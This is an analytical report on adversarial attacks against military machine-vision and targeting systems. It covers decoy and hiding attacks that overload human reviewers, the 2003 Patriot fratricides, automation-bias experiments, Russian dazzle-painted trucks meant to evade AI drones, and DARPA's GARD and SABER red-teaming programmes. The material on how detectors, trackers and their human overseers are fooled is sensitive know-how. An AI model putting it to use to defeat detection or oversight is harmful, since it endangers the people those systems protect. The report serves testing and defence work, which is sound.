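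The patches give the reviewers slightly less work, and nothing in their queue looks unusual. The decoys triple the work. With only 10 reviewer hours available, the reviewers can either spend 10 seconds on each alert instead of 30 or leave two-thirds of the alerts unread. In the second case they would miss about 60 of the 90 real trucks the detector had found, so an appearing attack can also hide real targets.

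Reviewers could look for missed trucks by watching some of the unflagged video. Suppose they watch 10 of the 200 hours, chosen at random, and each truck drives past only once. They would see about one missed truck every two days without patches, and almost three a day with them. This would double their workload, and they would still miss most of the hidden trucks, but within about a week they would probably notice that the detector was missing more than usual.

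### The Tornado

Some of the best public evidence on how military operators handle a machine's mistakes comes from accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One shootdown began with a wrong label and the other with a false track. Neither involved an adversarial attack, but these are the errors that an appearing attack tries to cause.

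The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its system began tracking the Tornado. The symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery. The crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

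The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Several checks could still have saved the aircraft. The most direct was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded radio query.

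| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit didn't display |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Wider air picture | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Waiting | The crew had about one minute to decide, and the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed |

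The software used the missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying the track, and when the crew checked for a reply, its absence seemed to confirm the label. A single fault on the Tornado explains why neither the software nor the crew found a reply, so the crew's check added little independent evidence.

The crew followed the rules of engagement. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence says they were fully trained. Both could be true if the crew had finished its training but had little experience.

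### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a check. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but kept their launchers on standby, so Patriot couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how this check failed. Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of human factors in the shootdowns. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the defence from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for the launchers to be prepared, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

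The interceptor had its own seeker, which switched on as it approached the supposed missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004), and died instantly. The seeker was a second sensor, but its purpose was to find a target, and it didn't correct the first sensor's mistake.

A person gave an order between the false detection and the launch, but he either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias. He doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

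### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. At that ratio, even a very low error rate per flight can make a large share of the alerts false.

If the software had mistaken one in 1,000 of the 41,000 friendly flights for a missile, crews would have seen 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so 82 percent of the missile alerts would have been wrong. The real misclassification rate isn't public, and many flights never came near a battery. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, but those two shootdowns meant that two of its 11 engagements were mistakes.

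The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown. The links for sharing and matching tracks between Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships were inadequate, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than skies with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, and changing the software, displays and training.

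The crews' trust in the system had some basis. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Waiting would have been a reasonable response to the Tornado's track, but it could have been fatal if the track had been a real missile.

Hawley is less confident that more operator control would help. He argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. The general who requested his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley considers a system with a poorly trained crew fully automatic in practice, even if the crew has the authority to stop it.

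He also warns against keeping people too closely involved when many missiles arrive at once, because they may be overwhelmed. He wants operators to practise on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching crews how to question a label. But it had not made the training much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

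### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it in 9,000 adults across nine countries, using a task loosely similar to a Patriot crew's. Participants looked at a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

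Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When they had AI advice, harder images raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Describing the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised it by 1.7 points. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

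These figures don't directly measure misplaced trust. In untimed practice rounds, participants identified only 53 percent of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50 percent, so they had little accuracy to lose by taking advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer from the image, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the comparison group.

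Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. These estimates still include people whose first answer was wrong, so they had no correct answer to abandon. If half of the advice was wrong, and first answers were as accurate as in practice (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for the public), wrong advice led cadets to abandon about 10 percent of their correct answers and the public to abandon about 35 percent.

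The cadets were harder to mislead, but the reason is uncertain. They had more education in AI and were also much better at recognising the aircraft. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they acknowledge they can't prove that training caused it. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust of the AI, because the count seems to include people whose first answer already matched the correct advice and who had nothing to change. The analysis covers 1,592 trials, close to the total of about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice that the public sample should have had (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9).

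Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. In each trial, participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall the mark. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

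When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell to 54 and 41 percent, from overall starting levels of 72 and 65 percent. The machine's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their answers 65 percent of the time when the verdict appeared in a text box and 68 percent of the time when it came from a talking humanoid.

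Holbrook and colleagues say that the task doesn't represent real military procedures. Participants also couldn't look at the evidence again, so they had only a brief memory to compare with the robot's answer. People who were more confident in their first answer were more likely to keep it. The cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide, which may partly explain why wrong advice misled them less often.

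### What the operator's display shows

An analyst who sees the whole image can check a label against the object. If a patch makes a detector label a truck as a bus, the object still looks like a truck with a strange pattern on its roof, so the analyst can reject the label without knowing anything about adversarial attacks. But an operator who sees only a box, a label and a score has nothing to compare them with. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position, because its screen showed a missile symbol and the IFF check seemed to confirm it.

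An effective patch is often large enough for a person to see. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the roof decal worked well only when it was at least about 47 pixels wide. An analyst would easily see a decal that size in the full image, but might take it for ordinary camouflage. If the display shrinks the image to a thumbnail, the analyst may not be able to recognise either the pattern or the truck.

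The display also affects whether an operator can catch a tracking error. In the tracker hijacking example, an operator watching the video could see the box leave the truck. On a map that shows only an icon for each track, the same error would look like a vehicle slowing down and reversing.

Confidence scores can make the problem worse. The umbrella in the FlyTrap tests worked by making the tracker assign high confidence to the wrong box. If reviewers check only low-scoring detections to save time, they could miss this kind of attack.

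Few experiments have tested people on manipulated images. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used software to add signs of cancer to breast X-rays or remove them. The altered images fooled a diagnostic AI in 69 percent of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, and adding them worked in 209 of 319.

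Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether images were real, without having to make a diagnosis. They identified between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes. Zhou and colleagues also showed them 100 real images beside the altered versions, with the differences marked in a third image. In the next test, two of the five became significantly worse at recognising real images.

This task is harder than spotting a patch, because the software changed the features doctors use for diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues say that sticker-like patches are often obvious, and that an expert may catch subtler noise because the AI's diagnosis no longer matches the image. They didn't test either case. The specialists also had an advantage over a working analyst, because half of the images in the main tests were fake and "not real" was a possible answer. An analyst may go months without seeing an attack and have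 no reason to suspect one.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that vulnerability to adversarial attack is a design problem rather than an operator problem, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. This is mostly right for displays, since an analyst can't inspect video that the system doesn't provide. But the Patriot changes show that an armed force can still alter training and the authority to fire after a system enters service. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence.

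Public accounts of recent practice contain more about speed than about what reviewers see. Kahn and colleagues cite press reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war with Iran, and that it gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. They also cite earlier work in which a 20-person Army unit used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Neither account includes the time spent checking each detection, the share that analysts rejected, or how often they could see the original video. A smaller staff could check just as carefully if the software removed only routine work, but would have less spare capacity if decoys tripled the number of alerts.

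### What trained operators can correct

The two Patriot shootdowns aren't enough to estimate how often human review fails, because the reports don't give the number of wrong labels that crews rejected during the war. Shooting down a friendly aircraft leads to an investigation, but correctly ignoring a false track may leave no public record.

Trained operators will probably catch many errors if they have the right information. The board of inquiry thought a wider air picture would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply. An analyst who knows that a road is closed, or that a supposed launcher has stood in the same field for a year, has evidence that a patch can't alter. The West Point results also suggest that people who are good at a task can resist wrong advice, at least when they can check it against an image.

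Kahn and colleagues tested only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. They could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A hiding attack relies on errors of omission, so the experiment did not measure whether the cadets would notice a truck that the software had missed. Training could help an analyst who is already watching the video, but not one who receives only alerts.

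A detector's good record may also make an attack on it harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets likewise changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been tested extensively. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the tests resemble the conditions of use. But a detector can pass years of tests on ordinary trucks and still fail on a patched one, and an analyst who knows only its usual accuracy has no reason to check that truck more closely.

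Teaching operators to distrust the system can also lead them to reject correct identifications. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In the drone example, the detector found 90 real trucks and missed 10. Reviewers who became suspicious enough to reject 10 percent of the real trucks it found would lose another nine.

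## Striped Russian trucks in 2026: a battlefield attempt to confuse machine vision

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns began circulating online. Ukrainian drones that use software to recognise vehicles were attacking supply roads far behind the front, and most commentators took the paint to be an attempt to confuse that software. No public measurement shows whether it worked.

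### What the photographs show

On 30 May, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express published one of the first reports, which described a single KamAZ truck with contrasting geometric stripes, according to United24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described pictures of KamAZ and Ural trucks in at least two patterns, one of fairly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most outside surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick couldn't tell whether crews had added any black or only painted white over the usual dark green.

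The photographs don't show how many trucks had the paint, and none of the main reports quotes a Russian official on its purpose. The idea that it was meant to confuse machine vision is therefore an inference from the timing and the design. The inference is reasonable, because the patterns make a truck easier for a person to see, which would be an odd choice against human pilots.

Many reports compared the trucks to the "dazzle" ships of the First World War, whose patterns made it harder for submarine crews to judge range and course. Ukrainian analysts cited in УНИАН's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* objected that a trick against optical rangefinders makes little sense against machine vision. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but the experts who think the stripes might work propose a different mechanism.

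### How the Hornet hunts

The drone named most often in these reports is the Hornet, a US-made fixed-wing attack drone with a polystyrene body. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, says it reportedly costs $6,000, while Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026) puts the price at about 4,000 euros. The Lrytas article also says the drone's developers trained it on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment.

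An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps explained the tactics to Altman (2026) in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. The basic Hornet has a range of 50 km, but his corps's drones, with modified engines and added Starlink satellite links, can reach 250 km. Each unit gets a section of road, intelligence staff say which vehicles matter most, and the drones fly along the road looking for them.

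Accounts differ on how much of the search the software does. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" attack, in which an operator selects an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone flies into it. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) cites a general description by Ukraine's defence ministry of its medium-range drones, in which an operator flies the drone to a set area and onboard software then takes over, recognises a target, locks on and puts the drone into a dive. A striped truck can benefit from the software's failure only if the detector is doing the searching.

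### Unfamiliar paint and computed patterns

Most attacks in the research literature use perturbations that the attacker computes against the target model or a substitute for it. Nothing public shows that anyone computed the truck patterns this way. The experts quoted on the patterns describe something simpler, a truck that doesn't look like the trucks in the training images.

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns for itself to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. He said dazzle patterns would "certainly have an effect" on its performance if its training images contained none. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they differ from the images the model learned from.

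A crew doesn't need a model to design unfamiliar paint, and the paint could affect every detector trained on similar photographs. But the crew can't predict how large the effect will be, or make the detector choose a particular wrong label. Stripes might have little effect on a detector that relies mostly on the shape of the cab and cargo bed.

In the Australian team's digital tests on cars, random patterns lowered a detector's average score by 22 to 51 percent, which gives a rough idea of how much a pattern can do without being computed to fool a detector. If stripes had the same effect, a truck that normally scores 0.9 would score between 0.44 and 0.70, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would often still report it. A distant or dusty truck that normally scores 0.6 would fall to between 0.29 and 0.47, and the detector would miss it. Stripes might therefore work mainly on trucks that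 already score only slightly above the threshold. The comparison is loose because those tests used a different detector and covered only the roof.

Fast Company (2026) also describes the paint as an attack on the confidence score, and cites academic research on "carefully designed visual noise" as support. That support is weak, because the stripes may have been painted without any calculation.

The trucks' appearance doesn't show whether someone computed the patterns, since the road-sign stickers that Eykholt and colleagues computed were also black and white. Russia may have had a Hornet to study. The Azov officer named the Hornet and another drone, the Darts, but refused to name other types because Russia had not yet captured one, which suggests that it had already recovered the two he named. If engineers could read the recognition software from the wreckage, they could compute a pattern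 against it. The variety of designs is weak evidence that the patterns were improvised instead.

### From the search to the dive

Newdick thinks the paint is meant to prevent detection while a drone searches on its own, rather than to disrupt the final attack. How much the paint could help depends on how far away the detector normally finds a truck. In the Ukrainian report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found, struck. Now without an operator"), Мартищенко quotes a description of AI spotting a target from a kilometre away, when a person might not see it at all.

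If stripes cut that distance to 500 metres, a drone flying at 100 km/h would get its alert 18 seconds later and would miss a truck parked 700 metres to one side of its path. But a drone following a road passes almost directly over the trucks on it. The paint would only delay detection of those trucks, unless it also worked at close range.

Broad stripes stay visible from higher up than the finely detailed decals simulated by Shrestha and colleagues, which blurred as height increased. A half-metre stripe is 2.5 pixels wide when each pixel covers 20 centimetres, so the camera can still record it. At one metre per pixel the stripes merge into grey, but an 8-metre truck is then only 8 pixels long and hard to recognise in any paint.

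The stripes probably protect the truck much less once an operator has selected it, because a tracker like those in the FlyTrap tests stores a template that includes the stripes. Their strong contrast could even make the truck easier to follow.

A thermal camera may not record the pattern. Defense Express, as quoted by Lrytas, said that an operator using one might not notice the paint. Newdick makes the same objection, especially for longer infrared wavelengths. Fast Company calls a striped truck "thermally identical to any other", which is probably too strong. Dark paint warms more than white paint in sunlight, so faint stripes might appear on a sunny day and fade at night. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from a London defence think tank, leaves the question open, saying that the result depends partly on how a drone combines its ordinary and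 thermal cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature.

A drone could miss a striped truck even if its thermal camera reads the truck correctly, depending on how the drone combines its evidence. The defence ministry says its software distinguishes real equipment from decoys by geometry, surface texture and heat. A striped truck with a warm engine has the right shape and heat but the wrong texture. The software might reject the truck as a decoy if all three must match, but it would accept it if two are enough. The ministry hasn't published its rule, and the reports don't establish which of the drones used against these trucks carry thermal cameras.

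### Who authorises the strike

A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human", and that AI may help with parts of the process. The Azov officer told Altman that the software can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator, but that his corps' policy is for the operator to decide. He said "usually" when describing who takes the final decision, which allows for exceptions that Brave1's "always" rules out.

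LB.ua's *Сили оборони застосовують уже понад 70 систем на базі ШІ* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry repeated in August that the final decision stays with a person. The ministry also said that Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 types of system with AI or machine vision, and that it wanted all drones at the front to have such technology.

These statements are compatible if one describes a policy and the other a technical capability. But "authorised" could mean that a pilot watched the truck throughout, that an operator approved a target boxed on a screen, or that someone sent the drone to hunt for targets in a certain area. The paint would have a different effect in each case.

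| Who finds the truck | Who approves the attack | Likely effect of the stripes |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot watching the video | The pilot | The truck is easier to find |
| The software | An operator who sees only flagged objects | The operator may never see the truck, but will easily recognise it if the software flags it |
| The software | Nobody, once the drone is in its hunting area | The truck may escape, unless the software has learned the pattern |

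Newdick argues that the paint is worth using only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. Distance from the front doesn't guarantee this, because a satellite link can let an operator watch from far away. An Economist article reprinted by Infobae in July said people still flew most combat drones remotely and were unlikely to be fooled. The paint could become more useful as software does more of the searching. RFE/RL notes that choose-and-forget attacks could let one operator oversee several drones at once, and such an operator would have little time to look for trucks the software had missed.

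### Tyres on bombers and the speed of retraining

Russia had tried something similar with parked aircraft. Satellite images from 2023 showed Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to defeat missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored pictures. It quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane."

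Moore's remark supports only the claim that such a covering can confuse recognition models, though the article treats it as confirmation of Russia's purpose. She gave no figures. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* had earlier said it was unknown how well the tyres worked. It also suggested that they might break up an aircraft's infrared signature, a possible advantage over stripes.

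Moore mainly wanted troops in the field to be able to label new images and quickly have a model retrained on them. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. Humphreys expects the same cycle with the trucks. Developers would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern.

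The outcome depends on two times. Suppose Ukraine needs T days to retrain its detectors after a new pattern appears, and Russia changes the pattern every P days. If T is shorter than P, the paint has an effect for a fraction

T / P

of the time. If retraining takes a week and the pattern changes every 30 days, that is 23 percent. With Moore's figures, T is always longer than P and the detector never catches up.

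This simple calculation probably favours Russia too much. Crews have to repaint every truck, while developers can train one model and copy it to many drones. Developers may not need thousands of real photographs either, since they could add artificial stripes to the truck images they already have. A detector trained on enough different patterns might learn to ignore paint, so a new pattern would achieve little. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to handle an unlimited number of patterns. He also points out that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

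On roads that military and civilian vehicles share, a detector that learns to ignore paint could flag more civilian trucks as military, because green paint and a "Z" may be among the few visible differences between them. De Cubber warned that a detector trained on military buses shouldn't extend the label to school buses. Such mistakes would give operators more false alarms to reject, and a drone attacking without an operator could kill civilians.

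More recently, Russian troops repainted an ammunition truck in bright civilian colours to hide it from AI-guided drones, according to Цензор.НЕТ's *Дронарі SIGNUM уразили замасковану російську вантажівку з боєприпасами для РСЗВ "Ураган"*. Operators from a Ukrainian drone battalion found the truck anyway and destroyed it. It's unclear from the report whether any recognition software had missed it first.

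### Evidence of an effect

Public reports don't show that anyone has measured the stripes' effect. They don't count strikes on striped and plain trucks separately, describe a test of a Ukrainian detector on a striped vehicle, or mention a model retrained to recognise striped trucks. The Economist article adds only that some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns too, presumably to confuse interceptor drones, and that Brave1 claims Ukraine is adapting faster than Russia.

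The Azov officer said on 9 June that Russia had no effective way to protect its supply trucks. He was talking about all its countermeasures, including nets and men with shotguns posted every 50 metres, and striped trucks had first been reported only ten days earlier. He also had a reason to discourage the Russians. According to Lrytas, an open-source group counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but the paint was first reported only at the end of that month.

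Strike videos can't show whether the stripes work. Drone units publish their hits, so a truck that escaped because the software missed it wouldn't appear. Even a video of a striped truck being destroyed wouldn't show that the detector had recognised it, because a person might have spotted it instead.

Complete records might still be hard to interpret. Fast Company cites a 1918 British Admiralty analysis that found submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47 percent of sailings and unpainted ships on 1.12 percent. But 43 percent of the painted ships hit by torpedoes sank, compared with 54 percent of the unpainted ones. The navy may have painted the ships that sailed the most dangerous routes, and Russian units could likewise be painting the trucks that face the most danger.

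A controlled test would avoid that problem. Someone with a Hornet could fly it repeatedly over the same truck, with and without stripes, and record whether and at what distance the software flagged the truck. If the software normally flags a plain truck on 90 percent of passes and a striped one on 60 percent, about 32 independent passes over each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

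## From GARD to SABER: how the US military tests models and whole systems

Repeated flights over the same truck, with and without stripes, would test a whole system rather than the model alone. The US defence research agency DARPA has funded both kinds of test. Its GARD programme built software for attacking models and scoring the results. Its newer SABER programme plans to attack complete ground vehicles and drones in the field.

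### What Armory measured

DARPA (2019) launched GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to develop new defences, because existing ones protected only against specific, predefined attacks. Two years later, DARPA (2021) released the programme's test tools to the public. The main one, Armory, is a virtual testbed in which researchers can repeat the same attack on the same model and data. It draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, refers testers to both tools.

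Each Armory scenario sets rules for the attacker. One image scenario limits a patch to a quarter of the picture and records the model's accuracy, the size of the perturbation, and how much computing the attack and defence require. That limit is reasonable for a picture cropped around one object, but a quarter of a full HD drone frame is about 650 times the area of the 40-by-20-pixel truck from the tracking example.

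Other scenarios include later stages of perception. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* covers detectors that combine camera and depth data, and includes some overhead images. CARLA is a driving simulator, so the scenes are computer-generated. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* uses 20 videos to evaluate a tracker that follows several objects at once.

| Test | Detection | Association | Combined |
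|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial Patch attack | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Robust DPatch attack | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| No attack, with defence | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Robust DPatch attack, with defence | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The detection score falls when the system misses objects or reports false ones. The association score measures how consistently each object keeps one identity, and the combined score is roughly the square root of the product of the two. The defence compresses each frame as a JPEG to remove fine detail. Even with no attack, it lowered the tracker's score to 0.42, below the undefended tracker's score under the Robust DPatch attack.

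The stronger attack cut the detection score by almost two-thirds but barely changed the association score. Tracks may still have been lost, because the association score averages only over correctly detected boxes. A car that the patch hides throughout the video drops out of that average. False boxes on the patch could also lower the detection score without affecting the real cars' tracks. The three scores don't distinguish between hidden cars and false boxes.

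Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* tests trackers that follow one target. On the test set, the average overlap (IoU) between the tracker's box and the true box fell from 0.52 to 0.15 under attack. A score of 0.15 could come from a tracker that performed normally for the first 29 percent of each video and then lost the target for good, or from one whose box overlapped the target slightly in every frame. An attack drone in its final dive would probably miss the truck with the first tracker, but might still hit it with the second.

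### What official guidance asks for

The US National Academies studied AI testing for the Air Force. The study's chapter on attacks, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), recommends different tests for a model alone and for a larger system that contains it. Developers should test the model alone on data held back from training, and a red team, which plays the enemy, should look for weaknesses in the software and its supply chain. Once the model is part of a larger system, testers should also let the red team manipulate the sensors' input. If the system has a monitor to catch AI failures, testers should deliberately make the AI fail and check that the monitor detects the failure.

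The report also advises tuning a model for its mission. A targeting system may need few false alarms, even if it misses more targets, while a surveillance system may need the reverse. The detection threshold controls this tradeoff and affects which attacks are easier, so testers should use the threshold that the system will have in service.

The report finds that attacks requiring free access to the model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems. The same chapter weakens this finding by noting that an attacker can develop an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it. It also finds that standard research datasets can't adequately simulate operational attacks, and that how attacks affect people working with AI is poorly understood.

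These are recommendations, but the National Academies also quote an official rule, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. It makes DOT&E responsible for evaluating whether weapons under its oversight have met standards for rigorous testing "in realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". This requirement applies to whole systems, but the quoted passage doesn't specify which attacks to try or what to record at each stage. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it may not apply to surveillance software such as Maven.

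In March 2025 the Pentagon had an established procedure for testing cybersecurity but no equivalent for testing AI against attacks, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, told potential bidders that no Defense Department organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, or a suitable place for them to test.

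### What SABER is meant to find out

DARPA's *SABER* page says that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to military systems remain largely unknown. The programme aims to build an exemplary red team to measure those risks with printed patterns, computed perturbations, hacking and electronic warfare. Bastian told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing had been "overly focused on the model".

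DARPA's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes earlier research as giving an upper bound on how effective attacks could be. Researchers often had full access to the model and complete control of its input, which an enemy would rarely have. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, also warn that academic attacks may fail in the real world. They cite RAND's report in support, so their warning is only partly independent of it.

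Most per-frame success rates can fairly be called upper bounds, but they do not limit an attack's effect on a complete system. In the 2019 tracker hijacking test, attacking three frames could leave a false track in place for another 60, while a test of the detector alone would have counted three errors.

SABER consists of two exercises, each with four week-long experiments spread over nine months.

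| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Camera, thermal, lidar, radar, GPS | Camera, possibly thermal |
| Main measure | Average speed towards a goal | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed |

The red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the experiments will vary how much the attackers know, from full access to almost none, and the attackers will have to consider several sensors at once. They may hack the system, but only to affect its AI, so taking over the steering directly is out of scope. Improving the target's defences is also out of scope, although the red team will report its findings to the target's owners.

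### How SABER scores an attack

The DARPA solicitation scores the red team with the formula

effectiveness = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. A vehicle that averages 8 metres per second normally and 4 under attack has a P of 0.5. The formula includes a baseline measured without an attack, which some of the stop-sign experiments lacked.

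The combined score can rise even when the attack affects the vehicle no more than before, so anyone assessing the vehicle needs P on its own. Suppose the weights are a half, a quarter and a quarter, and T and C are both 0.8. The score is 1/0.65, or 1.54. If the red team then halves its time and cost, the score rises by 44 percent to 2.22. That would exceed DARPA's target of 40 percent for the last experiment in each exercise, even though the vehicle slowed down no more than before.

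Average speed also reflects the effects of some attacks better than others. A pattern that makes the vehicle brake for an obstacle that isn't there lowers its speed at once, but if a pattern hides a real boulder, the vehicle keeps its speed until it hits the boulder. Testers would therefore need to count collisions and near misses too. DARPA says it will also judge attacks by their effect on a human supervisor's decisions, but the formula has no separate term for those decisions.

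### Contracts and schedule

DARPA awarded SABER contracts to at least two companies on 1 February 2026. BAE Systems' contract is worth $3.9 million, according to the award notice, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin's is worth $4.7 million, according to the copy of the notice in BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. On 4 May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

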